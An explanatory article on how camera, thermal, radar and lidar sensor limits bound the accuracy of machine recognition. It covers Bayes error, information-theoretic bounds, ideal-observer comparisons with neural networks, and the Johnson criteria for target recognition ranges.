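# How Sensor Quality Limits Machine Recognition, and How Reliability Changes When Conditions Change

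## How does a sensor turn a scene into data for a recognition model?

Machine recognition is the automatic identification of objects, people, text or events in data from a camera or another sensor. Number-plate readers, pedestrian warning systems in cars and the target-finding software on some military drones all use it. Each relies on a recognition model, a program trained on examples to identify what is present in sensor data. The model receives only the sensor's data, called a measurement, so it cannot use any detail of the scene that the measurement leaves out.

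A recognition system can fail because the image lacks the necessary information, or because the model wasn't trained on images like it. For example, if a car passes a car park's plate reader quickly and far away on a dark evening, the picture might show only a grey smear where the plate should be. An 8 and a B would leave the same smear, so nobody could read the plate, and even a better program could only guess the more common character. If the operator then installs a new camera, its pictures might be sharp and easy for a person to read but show yellow plates as deep orange. A program that was trained only on the old camera's yellow could then fail to find the plate.

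In the first case, the information never reached the program, so the remedy is a better lens, more light or a shorter distance. In the second, the information is all in the picture, and a program trained on the new camera's pictures would read the plate easily, so the remedy is new training or different camera settings. The operator sees the same missing answer in both cases.

### From the lens to raw numbers

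A lens focuses light from each point of the scene onto a small spot on the sensor. The spot's shape is called the point-spread function, and neighbouring spots overlap. Khan and Gauch (2026) give a short argument in *Beyond Bayer* for why this blur can only weaken detail. A picture can be treated as a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. Because the spot spreads light out and cannot contain negative light, it in effect averages each pattern, which can lower the contrast between light and dark stripes but never raise it. In symbols, |p̂(ω)| ≤ 1 for every stripe frequency ω, where p̂ is the Fourier transform of the point-spread function.

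Noise makes the loss of contrast in fine stripes permanent. Without noise, software could restore the contrast by amplifying the stripes. But amplification also raises the noise, so stripes well below the noise level can't be recovered. *Operator-Based Information Theory for Imaging* (Wood, 2026) generalizes this by counting a pattern as recoverable only if the imaging chain transmits it with a strength above a threshold set by the noise. Even uniform dimming, which preserves the relative brightness of every part of a picture, can therefore destroy detail by pushing the weakest patterns below the threshold.

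The light then falls on a grid of photodiodes, usually one per pixel, and each produces a single number for its whole area. Detail much smaller than a pixel averages out. Stripes with fewer than two pixels per light-dark pair can appear in the data as broader stripes that do not exist in the scene. This effect is called aliasing, and the pixel values alone are not enough to distinguish the false stripes from real ones.

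Photodiodes cannot distinguish wavelengths, so manufacturers put a colour filter over each one. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, has one red, one blue and two green filters in every two-by-two block of pixels. The light a filter blocks is not recorded, so the camera later estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours. The survey *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) notes that two thirds of the colour values in a finished picture are therefore estimates.

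Colour in an image is also ambiguous because it depends on both the surface and the light falling on it. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (Chugunov, 2025) describes the light arriving at wavelength λ as I(λ) = E(λ)R(λ), where E is the illumination and R is the share of it that the surface reflects. The camera records only the product, so a pink flower in neutral light and a white flower in magenta light can give the same picture. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge about the lamp or the flower.

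Then there is noise. The European Machine Vision Association's Standard 1288, in the release of EMVA (2021), models a pixel as a counter: photons arrive, a fraction of them release electrons, and the electronics turn the charge into a voltage and the voltage into a number. Photons arrive at random, so the count fluctuates even under perfectly steady light. This is photon noise, or shot noise, and its variance equals the average count. It comes from physics and is the same for every make of camera. The circuits add read noise, which does depend on the make, and rounding to whole numbers adds a little more. If N is the average number of electrons that the light releases and r is the combined noise of circuits and rounding, also in electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

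SNR = N / √(N + r²)

With read noise of r = 5 electrons, a bright pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 100. The ratio falls to about 9 at 100 electrons and to 0.7 at 4 electrons, where the noise is larger than the signal. Doubling the ratio takes four times the light in a well-lit scene, but only twice the light in a very dim one, where read noise dominates.

The lens opening and exposure time control how many photons a pixel collects. A wider opening lets in more light but blurs whatever is nearer or farther than the point of focus. A longer exposure smears anything that moves. Raising the gain (the ISO setting) brightens the picture without collecting more photons, and as Chugunov explains, it multiplies both signal and noise.

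A pixel or its converter also reaches a maximum value above a certain exposure, so a white van and the sun's reflection in its windscreen can be recorded as the same number. The standard defines dynamic range as the ratio of this saturation exposure to the faintest usable exposure, where the signal equals the noise. If the range of brightness in a scene exceeds the sensor's dynamic range, the image loses detail in the shadows, the highlights or both at any exposure setting.

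### The camera's own processing

These numbers are the raw data, which most recognition models never receive. A chip called the image signal processor first turns them into a picture meant to look good to people, using the steps below in roughly that order. Designs vary, and some chips remove noise earlier or twice.

| Step | What it does | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Black level and lens shading | Subtracts the reading of an unlit sensor and brightens the dim edges | Changes form; reversible if the settings are known |
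| Demosaicing | Estimates the missing colours at each pixel | Adds none, and can distort fine detail |
| White balance | Divides each colour channel by an estimate of the light's colour | Changes form, unless bright values hit the maximum |
| Colour conversion and styling | Moves colours to a standard scale and gives them the maker's look | Mostly changes form; lost where several colours become one |
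| Tone mapping | Bends the brightness scale to fit fewer levels | The curve is reversible, the rounding after it is not |
| Noise reduction | Smooths out random variation | Loses some fine texture with the noise |
| Sharpening | Raises the contrast of edges | Changes form; restores nothing already lost |
| Shrinking and compression | Saves storage and bandwidth | Loses fine detail for good |

The smooth curve used in tone mapping can be undone exactly, but the rounding that follows loses information. *Mobile Computational Photography* puts raw data at 10 to 14 bits per value (1,024 to 16,384 levels) and the finished picture at 8 to 10 bits (256 to 1,024 levels). After rounding, several raw levels share one output level, so two dark greys that the sensor recorded as different may become identical. For its own test camera, *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines*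 (2026) treats tone mapping and colour correction as invertible and identifies noise reduction and demosaicing as the main sources of distortion, with JPEG compression adding further losses. JPEG splits the picture into patterns of different fineness and, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes, uses most of the storage for the coarse ones. Many encoders also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, a step that *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists under final encoding.

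None of these steps can add to what the sensor recorded about the scene. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of processing as fundamentally bounded by the sensor's original electrical signal. Whether a particular loss matters depends on the task. A model that only has to tell a lorry from a bicycle needs less detail than one that reads number plates.

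Steps that change only the form of the data preserve its information, but they can still make a model's answer wrong. Two manufacturers may buy the same processor chip and tune it differently. Some sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions. According to *Mobile Computational Photography*, models for Asia and South America often give slightly more vivid pictures than those for Europe and North America. A change of settings, without a new sensor, would therefore be enough to produce the orange plates in the car park. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots that act on camera images, which can behave differently in an unchanged scene if the images are processed differently.

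Feeding raw data straight to the model avoids the processor's losses but not the mismatch between cameras. Raw data keep each sensor's own colour response, bit depth and filter layout, whereas finished pictures share a standard colour scale. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) state in *RAWild* that cameras pointed at the same scene differ far more in their raw data than in their finished pictures.

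### Thermal imagers, radar and lidar

Wood divides any imaging system into a source of radiation, the path the radiation takes through or off the object, and a detector. An ordinary camera relies on the sun and lamps for light, so it fails in darkness and glare. Fog, dust and a dirty lens obstruct the path.

A thermal imager records infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so it works in complete darkness. Its image is close to a map of surface temperature, so printed letters may hardly show, and a person can be hard to tell from a wall of similar warmth. Ordinary window glass blocks the wavelengths most of these imagers use, and dense fog or heavy rain weakens the signal.

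Radar and lidar supply their own radiation. Radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes. The delay gives the distance, and a shift in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the sensor. Darkness does not affect radar, and fog and dust affect it little, but its angular detail is coarse. Metal returns a much stronger echo than a human body does, and echoes that bounce off a wall or a guard rail can make objects appear in the data that are not there. Lidar times the return of laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The points show shapes precisely at close range but become sparser with distance. Fog, snow, spray and dust scatter the pulses, and very dark or mirror-like surfaces may send almost nothing back.

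All of these devices sample, add noise, saturate and round, so the distinction between losing information and changing its form applies to them too. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, such as commercial cameras, thermal imagers and small drones. A drone maker who buys a camera module designed for consumer video gets its optical limits and usually its picture tuning.

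### Training data, test data and what changes between them

A recognition model learns from training data, a collection of measurements each labelled with the right answer. Developers then use test data, a separate collection not used in training, to estimate how well the model works. ImageNet-1k, a widely used set of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for checks during development and 100,000 for the final test. *Effect of Camera Choice on Image-Classification Inference* (Brown, Nguyen and Raj, 2024) gives these figures and adds that the cameras and settings behind such collections are usually unknown or unpublished. Chugunov cites an estimate that 94% of the images on the internet were taken with phones, which means that most internet image collections consist largely of phone pictures.

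Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it can mislead when the thing of interest is rare. If 50 of 1,000 test images contain a pedestrian, a program that always reports "no pedestrian" is 95% accurate but useless. Engineers therefore also count misses, where the model fails to report something present, and false alarms, where it reports something absent. A model with 5 misses and 19 false alarms on those images is 97.6% accurate, but it misses 10% of the pedestrians. It raises a false alarm on only 2% of the images without a pedestrian, yet about 30% of its alarms are false.

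Most models also give each answer a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 meant to express how likely the answer is to be right. The operator can set a threshold and act only on answers that score above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

All such figures apply to data like the test data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and Baek and colleagues separate two physical causes. A sensor shift comes from a different sensor, setting or processing chain while the scenes stay the same. An environment shift comes from changes in the world in front of the sensor. Baek and colleagues use "environment" for lighting conditions and treat the framing and arrangement of objects separately, but for a system in the field it is more practical to include weather and viewpoint too. Researchers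 often imitate both kinds of shift by editing existing photographs. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) note in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* that these edits start from pictures already captured and processed, so they cannot recover what was lost when the image was formed. For example, brightening a dark photograph does not give the same picture as a longer exposure.

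A shift of either kind can cause a mismatch, lose information, or do both. At night, the sensor receives fewer photons, and streets look unlike the daytime streets in the training data. Brown and colleagues point out that a camera with a wider angle of view makes the same object smaller in the picture. At the same resolution, the object covers fewer pixels, and its surroundings fill more of the frame, perhaps more than in the training pictures. In principle, retraining can separate the two causes. If the same kind of model is trained afresh on plenty of pictures from the new camera, the errors that disappear were due to mismatch. For the errors that remain, either the information is missing or that kind of model is not good enough to use it.

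## How accurate could any model be with a given sensor?

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any model could reach from the same measurements. It depends on the sensor, the task and the conditions, but not on the model. Engineers need to know it to tell whether the errors that remain after retraining come from missing information or from the model.

### The Bayes error

Suppose a car park's camera records 90% of characters sharply and turns the other 10% into identical grey smears. Of the smeared characters, 60% are 8s and 40% are Bs. Because the smears are identical, the best any program can do is read every sharp character correctly and answer "8" for every smear. It is then wrong on 40% of the smears, which is 4% of all characters.

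The general formula follows the same reasoning. Let η(x) be the probability that an object belongs to class 1 when the measurement is x. The best rule always names the likelier class, so its chance of error at x is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write the Bayes error as the average of this quantity over all measurements:

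Err* = E[min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}]

*Thermodynamics of Classifiers* (Hasegawa, 2026) gives an equivalent form of the Bayes error based on how far the classes overlap. For two equally common classes, the Bayes error is half the area shared by the probability density curves of their measurements. It is 0% if the classes never produce the same measurement and 50% if their distributions are identical.

### How noise and light set the limit

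Most measurements are less clear-cut than a sharp character or a smear. A B has ink in its top left corner, where an 8 is rounded. Suppose the camera's reading at that corner averages 0 for an 8 and 2 for a B, the two characters are equally common, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation s shifts each reading up or down. The two bell curves have the same width, so a reading is more likely to come from the character whose average is nearer. The best rule therefore answers "8" below 1 and "B" above 1. It misreads an 8 when the noise is above +1 and a B when the noise is below −1. Each has the same probability, so

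Err* = Φ(−1/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

| Noise s in one frame | Best possible error, one frame | Best possible error, average of four frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 15.9% |

The last column follows from how independent noise adds up. The sum of four readings has a variance of 4s². Dividing the sum by four divides the variance by sixteen, which leaves s²/4, or a standard deviation of s/2. Averaging reduces only noise that differs from frame to frame, so it does not remove the effect of a dirty lens or a blur that is the same in every frame.

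Real pictures have many pixels, and weak clues from each of them add up. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) uses the many-pixel version of the same formula, which replaces 1/s with the distance between the two average pictures divided by twice the noise. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The lowest possible error rate is 46% if two classes differ by a fifth of the noise in a single pixel, and it falls to 15.9% if they differ by that much in 100 pixels.

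The amount of light determines how large the noise is compared with the signal. If two classes release 100 and 110 electrons on average in one pixel, the gap is 10 electrons and the photon noise is also about 10, so the lowest possible error rate is about 31%. With four times the light, the averages are 400 and 440, the gap is 40, and the noise is about 20, so the error rate falls to about 16%. With sixteen times the light, it falls to about 2.5%. Where photon noise dominates, four times the light helps as much as averaging four frames. In a very dim scene, where read noise dominates, one long exposure is better than several short ones because the circuits add their noise once instead of once per frame.

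### Why processing cannot lower the limit

Information theory measures in bits how much a measurement reveals about a label. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely options. The mutual information I(y; x) between a label y and a measurement x is the average number of bits by which x reduces the uncertainty about y. If z is any processed version of x, the data-processing inequality states that

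I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

In other words, no processing of a measurement can add information about the label. The proof splits the information that x and z carry together in two ways:

I(y; x, z) = I(y; x) + I(y; z | x)

I(y; x, z) = I(y; z) + I(y; x | z)

I(y; z | x) is the information z adds about y once x is known. It is zero because z comes from x alone. I(y; x) therefore equals I(y; z) + I(y; x | z). Since I(y; x | z) is never negative, I(y; x) is at least as large as I(y; z).

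Turgeman and Tirer prove the matching result for errors, that processing a measurement never lowers its Bayes error. A program that receives the original measurement x could run the processing itself as its first step, so any accuracy achievable from the processed version z is also achievable from x. This holds even for a denoiser trained on millions of other pictures, since its output for a given picture still depends only on that picture. Such a denoiser can make an imperfect model more accurate, but it leaves the Bayes error unchanged or raises it.

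The inequality does not apply to changes made to the light before detection, because these change the measurement itself. *Single-Photon Image Classification* (2020) gives an extreme case in which the limit can be calculated. The task is to recognize a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel pictures, after detecting a single photon that has passed through the picture. The only data is the pixel where the photon landed, so the best strategy is to guess the digit most likely to send a photon there. No program can exceed 22.96% accuracy this way, compared with 10% for random guessing. With the same pictures, at least 41.27% is possible if an optical device first transforms the photon's state so that the paths through different parts of the picture interfere. This second result was theoretical, and *First Photon Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the earlier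 paper proposed no way to build the device.

### From bits to errors

Fano's inequality converts a number of bits into a minimum error. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state its standard form for M equally likely classes:

error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

where I is the mutual information in bits. Identifying one of ten classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If a measurement carries only 1.5 bits about the class, the error of any model is at least 1 − 2.5/3.32, or about 25%.

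The "+ 1" is a simplification that weakens the bound. *Quantum information theory* gives the exact form with a short proof, which breaks the remaining uncertainty about the class into two parts. One is whether the model's answer is wrong, which is worth at most H(p) bits if p is the error rate and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The other is which class is right when the answer is wrong, which is worth at most log₂(M − 1) bits and arises in a share p of cases. Together they must cover the uncertainty that the measurement leaves:

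H(p) + p log₂(M − 1) ≥ log₂ M − I

For ten classes and 1.5 bits, the exact form raises the lower bound on error from about 25% to about 30%. With two classes, the simplified form gives a useless bound of zero or less, but the exact form still works.

Even the exact form of Fano's inequality gives only a lower bound on the error, and the best possible error may be higher. In the example of the 8 and the B with s = 1, the reading carries about 0.49 bits, so the inequality allows an error as low as 11.5%, but the best possible error is 15.9%.

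More bits do not always mean fewer errors either. A sensor might settle a yes-or-no question perfectly 60% of the time and return a blank picture otherwise. It carries 0.6 bits, and since a model has to guess on the blanks, the lowest possible error rate (the Bayes error) is 20%. Another sensor might always return a clear picture that points to the wrong answer 15% of the time. It carries only 0.39 bits, but its Bayes error is 15%. The first sensor may still be the better choice for a system that can hand over to a person, since a blank picture is easy to notice.

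Wood makes a more basic objection, that mutual information is the wrong measure for physical imaging. To calculate it, an engineer has to assume how often each scene occurs and how the noise is distributed. These assumptions are often guesses or mathematical conveniences, and changing them changes the result even if the camera stays the same. Wood adds that mutual information does not distinguish detail that the optics have destroyed from detail that is merely hard to reconstruct. Two cameras can have similar mutual information but destroy different patterns.

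Wood's alternative measures describe the device alone. One of them, the irreversibility index, is the share of patterns that the device transmits too weakly to recover. If a camera transmits four patterns at strengths of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and noise hides everything below 0.2, the index is 25%. Halving the light lowers the third pattern to 0.15 and raises the index to 50%.

Mutual information depends on the assumed scenes, as Wood says, but accuracy depends on both the scenes and the task. Because the irreversibility index ignores the task, it cannot predict an error rate, and Wood accepts that task-based measures serve a different, complementary purpose. The index also still relies on some assumptions, because its threshold depends on the noise, the tolerance for error and the typical strength of patterns in the scene. It suits a comparison of cameras whose future use is unknown. For a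 stated task, the Bayes error is a more direct measure than the index or mutual information.

### A neural network against an ideal observer

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the signal and the noise, so they can calculate the best possible performance exactly. Vision scientists call a program that performs this well an ideal observer. Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, used one to find out how close a trained network comes to the limit.

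They simulated a simple monochrome camera with a near-perfect lens, about 300 photons per pixel and photon noise only. The task was to decide whether a faint, known pattern was present. The ideal observer needed no training. For each pixel, it calculated the probability of the recorded photon count N from the Poisson formula, e^(−λ) λ^N / N!, where λ is the expected count with or without the pattern. It then multiplied the probabilities over all pixels and chose the more likely case. They compared it with ResNet-18, a widely used image-recognition network, and a linear support vector machine, a simpler method that adds up the pixels using fixed weights. For every pattern and contrast, they trained the network from scratch on 300,000 simulated pictures and tested it on 5,000 more. They trained the support vector machine on 10,000 pictures because more did not improve it.

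Reith and Wandell scored each method by d′, which compares the rate of hits with the rate of false alarms. In the example of the 8 and the B, d′ would be 2/s. They then found the contrast at which each method reached d′ = 1.5, where an unbiased observer is right about 77% of the time. A more sensitive method reaches that score at a lower contrast.

| Pattern | Network's sensitivity, compared with the ideal observer | Support vector machine's sensitivity, compared with the ideal observer |
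|---|---|---|
| Regular stripes | 2.9% lower | 63% lower |
| Faces | 5.9% lower | About two thirds lower |
| Repetitive textures | 18% lower | 64% lower |
| Irregular textures | About two thirds lower | About two thirds lower |
| Stripes with all pixels shuffled | 70% lower | Just over 60% lower |

For stripes and faces, the network was so close to the limit that a better model could hardly improve on it. It also matched the ideal observer when a small striped patch could appear in any of 16 places, although uncertainty about its position halved the sensitivity of both.

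The test with shuffled stripes is the most useful for separating a sensor's limit from a model's weakness. Moving every pixel to a new, fixed position loses no information, and the ideal observer did as well as before. The network lost 70% of its sensitivity compared with the ideal observer, even though it was trained on shuffled pictures. The researchers attribute this to ResNet-18's early use of the same small filters all over the picture, which suits repetitive or coherent patterns but not ones without local order. They add that some medical images, such as those of skin rashes and bleeding in the retina, resemble the irregular textures.

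The amount of training data and the design of the network mattered too. ResNet-18 needed 100,000 to 300,000 pictures to reach the limit for a single striped pattern. Two older networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, had about half the ideal observer's sensitivity to faces.

The experiment used known patterns on a plain background, and few field tasks are that simple. *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation* (2026) extends the approach to backgrounds that vary at random. It trains a denoising network only on pictures without the signal. The network can then be used to approximate the ideal observer for any known signal added to those pictures, without retraining. In simulations with a randomly lumpy background, the approximation was close to the true ideal observer. No exact model exists of how ordinary photographs arise, so the best available substitute for them is a well-trained network. *Computer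 Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) calls such networks approximate ideal observers, because someone may always develop a better one. The error of the best existing model is therefore only an upper limit on the Bayes error, apart from chance variation in the test.

### Estimating the limit from data

Some researchers try to estimate the Bayes error directly from soft labels, which give a probability for each picture, such as "80% likely to be an animal", instead of a single answer. If the probabilities are exact, the estimate is the probability of the less likely answer, averaged over all the pictures, as in the formula for the Bayes error. With 10,000 pictures, this estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error 95% of the time.

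Exact probabilities are rarely available, so researchers often ask many people to label each picture and use the share who choose each answer. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong. Ushio and colleagues examined CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, using labels from about 50 people per picture. They grouped its ten categories into animals and everything else. Their estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the 0.05% error that an existing model had already achieved on the same pictures. They explain that the original labels in effect came from the pictures before shrinking, whereas the people who labeled them later saw only the tiny versions. Those people's disagreement made the pictures seem more ambiguous than they were for the model.

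Ushio and colleagues correct such labels with isotonic calibration. This method keeps the soft labels' ranking of the pictures, from least to most likely to show an animal, but adjusts the probabilities to fit the original answers. They prove that if the ranking is right, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of pictures grows. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. If half the pictures show animals and every picture gets a probability of 50%, the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the estimated error is 50% even if a model could classify every picture correctly.

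Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so researchers must also check estimates indirectly. The FeeBee procedure flips some labels at random and tests whether the estimate rises by the right amount. If the true limit is 5%, flipping 10% of the labels raises it to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 14%. A method whose estimate doesn't rise to match is unreliable, though one that passes this test could still be wrong about the original limit.

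Another approach uses measurements with ordinary labels, for example by checking how often an object's nearest neighbours in the data belong to a different class. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several such methods on artificial data for which they knew the lowest possible error rate. They ran 2,500 simulations for each combination of scenario, number of features and sample size. Their modest target was for 95% of a method's errors to fall within a range of 5 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate overall, but no method met all the researchers' requirements. To meet the target in all four scenarios, the nearest-neighbour method needed 1,000 samples per class with two features, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. In the hardest scenario, with twelve features and 2,500 samples per class,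 the best method's errors ranged from about −7 to +7 points.

A small photograph has thousands of pixel values, far more than the number of dimensions in that test. An engineer can first reduce each picture to a few features, but by the data-processing inequality this may raise the Bayes error. The estimate then applies to the features and may overstate the lowest error possible with the sensor. Wheat and colleagues also warn that these methods assume all the data follow one distribution, so mixed sources or a drifting sensor would cause problems. For most field systems, an estimate of the Bayes error is at best a rough guide. Comparing a model with the best one trained on the same sensor's data is usually more trustworthy, though it cannot show how much improvement is still possible.

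### Does the sensor set a ceiling?

Khan and Gauch sum up the data-processing inequality by stating that the sensor limits the information available to any later model, however large. This is a theorem for a single measurement and a fixed task, but the limit depends on more than the sensor.

How accurate a model could be with a given sensor depends on the task, as Khan and Gauch explain. A lens that blurs fine detail may preserve everything needed to name the main object in a picture but lose information needed to label every pixel. One sensor is better for every task only if its data could be turned into the other's, for example by adding noise. Neither a thermal imager's data nor a colour camera's can be turned into the other's, so the thermal imager may have the lower Bayes error for finding people at night but the higher one for reading number plates.

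The Bayes error also depends on how common each class is. In the example with averages of 0 and 2 and s = 1, suppose the class around 2 is pedestrians, who appear in only 5% of pictures. The rule with the fewest errors now reports a pedestrian only for values above about 2.5. The Bayes error drops from 15.9% to 4% with no change to the sensor, but the rule misses 68% of the pedestrians. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore extends the estimation methods to the balanced error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Its lowest possible value in this example is 15.9%, however rare pedestrians are. For a safety system, the balanced error or a limit on misses is more informative than the ordinary Bayes error.

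Outside knowledge can also lower the minimum possible error. If a number plate's format allows only a digit in a certain position, a smear there that could be an 8 or a B must be an 8. A map, an earlier frame or a second camera can also help, because none of them is derived from the smeared picture. Khan and Gauch write that even pooling data between vehicles cannot exceed the ceiling. That is true only if the ceiling is calculated from all the vehicles' data together, since pooling can exceed the ceiling for one vehicle's camera.

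Finally, a lower limit does not guarantee a more accurate model. A program that shrinks every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before analysing it may gain nothing from a camera with more pixels until somebody changes the program. But a model far above the limit can also gain a great deal from a better sensor. Turgeman and Tirer study a simple classifier that learns the average picture of each class from N training examples and assigns each new picture to the nearer average. Their approximate formula gives the following errors for pictures with 2,000 values, if the classifier is trained on data from the sensor it uses:

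| Training pictures per class | Error with the original sensor | Error with half the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 14% |
| Unlimited (the Bayes error) | 15.9% | 2.3% |

More training data would also reduce the error with the original sensor, to 24% with 1,000 pictures per class and 17% with 10,000. But even unlimited data could not bring it below 15.9%, whereas the quieter sensor reaches 14% with only 100 pictures per class.

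## How much resolution and how little noise does recognition need?

The Bayes error of a real camera is hard to estimate, so engineers usually choose cameras using empirical rules. The oldest rules use resolution, blur and noise to predict the probability that a person will recognize an object on a screen. Researchers have since tested how far these rules apply to neural networks.

### Johnson's experiments

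In 1958, John Johnson of the US Army's Night Vision Laboratory proposed a way to predict what people can see through a night-vision device. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) describes his method. Observers looked through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light, at military vehicles and at patterns of light and dark bars. Johnson found the finest bars they could make out when the pattern had the same contrast as the vehicle. He then calculated how many cycles, each made of one light bar and one dark bar, would fit across the vehicle's critical dimension, usually its height.

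Johnson distinguished four tasks. Detection means noticing that an object of interest is present, and orientation means telling which way it faces. Recognition means naming its class, such as truck or tank, and identification means naming the exact model. "Recognition" is narrower here than in "machine recognition", which covers all four tasks.

The number of cycles can be converted into a distance. Suppose a security camera has pixels 4 micrometres apart and a lens with a focal length of 8 mm. Each pixel then covers an angle of 0.5 milliradians, which is half a metre at a distance of one kilometre. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so the camera can resolve at most one cycle per milliradian. The number of resolvable cycles across an object is

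N = f × h / R

where f is the finest resolvable pattern in cycles per milliradian, h is the object's critical dimension in metres and R is its distance in kilometres. The table applies this formula to a car 1.5 metres high, using the cycle counts that Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list for a 50% chance of success.

| Task | Cycles needed | Pixels across the car's height | Distance |
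|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 | 1,500 m |
| Orientation | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 2.8 | 1,070 m |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 | 375 m |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 12.8 | 234 m |

These are best-case distances, because lens blur, haze and noise can hide patterns that the pixels are fine enough to record. The spread in Johnson's results for recognition, 4.0 ± 0.8 cycles, corresponds to distances from about 310 to 470 metres.

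A later equation gives the probability of success at other distances. If N50 is the number of cycles needed for a 50% chance, then

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50)

For recognizing the car, N50 is 4, and the equation gives these results:

| Distance | N/N50 | Chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 750 m | 0.5 | 11% |
| 375 m | 1 | 50% |
| 250 m | 1.5 | 82% |
| 188 m | 2 | 94% |

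The chance therefore rises from 11% to 94% as the distance falls to a quarter of its original value. These figures are averages for a group of observers with unlimited time. If observers have only t seconds to find the object, the probability is multiplied by 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average search time.

Contrast and noise affect recognition through f, the finest pattern that observers can make out. For a thermal imager, engineers measure the smallest temperature difference at which an observer can see bars of a given fineness. *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition* (Das and Singh, 2019) lists such measurements for two imagers. With one, observers needed a difference of 0.12 °C to see bars of 4 cycles per milliradian and 1.07 °C to see bars of 8 cycles. If fog reduced an object's apparent temperature difference from 1.07 to 0.12 °C, the same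 camera at the same distance would resolve half as many cycles, and a 94% chance of recognizing the object would fall to 50%.

### Where Johnson's rule becomes unreliable

Many designers remember Johnson's work only as a rule that detection takes four pixels on the object. Sjaardema and colleagues warn that designers often forget the conditions behind it, one of which is a simple background. They describe a 1983 study in which detection took 0.5 cycles in scenes with little clutter and 2.5 cycles in scenes with a lot. In the example, that would cut the detection distance for the car from 3,000 to 600 metres.

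Recognition range also depends on viewing angle. The Army's ACQUIRE model, introduced in 1990, replaced an object's height with the square root of its visible area and lowered N50 for recognition from 4 to 3. Under this model, a car that is 4.5 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high would be recognizable half the time at about 870 metres when viewed from the side, but only 550 metres when viewed from the front. Johnson's height rule gives 375 metres for both views. An N50 is therefore meaningful only with the size measure used to fit it.

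For early thermal imagers, the Army's model predicted the distance for a given probability to within 20% of field results. But Ratches and colleagues report evidence that its predictions became more optimistic as noise increased. The Army's war game therefore required a contrast of at least 0.02, since the model alone would have predicted identification at contrasts as low as 0.002. The model also describes only the average difficulty of a task, so it cannot predict how often observers will confuse two particular vehicles. Two similar Russian tanks, for example, are easier to confuse than a Russian tank and an American one.

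Observers also vary. In a 1969 study of letters and numbers, cited by Sjaardema and colleagues, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. In the Army's experiments, observers answered only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely rare. A recognition model with a low confidence threshold might appear to beat Johnson's figures simply because it produces more guesses.

A newer Army measure, targeting task performance (TTP), takes more of the picture into account. Johnson's rule depends only on the finest visible pattern, so it gives two cameras the same score even if one shows all the coarser patterns much more clearly. Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization*, define the newer measure as

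TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

where C is the object's contrast and CTF(ξ) is the faintest contrast at which a person using the camera can see stripes of fineness ξ. The integral covers all the stripes that are visible at the object's contrast. Multiplying TTP by the square root of the object's area and dividing by its distance gives a new cycle count, V. The probability curve keeps its form, but the usual exponent is 1.51 + 0.24(V/V50). This makes the curve less steep, with a 24% chance of success at half of V50 and 80% at twice V50.

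### Rating pictures taken from above

Analysts of satellite and aerial pictures use a different scale, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS). It runs from 0, for a picture too blurred, noisy or obscured to interpret, to 9, for one that shows centimetre-scale objects. A rating describes what an analyst could learn from the picture, so two pictures with the same number of pixels can have different ratings. Highly trained specialists assign the ratings, according to *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error* (2019).

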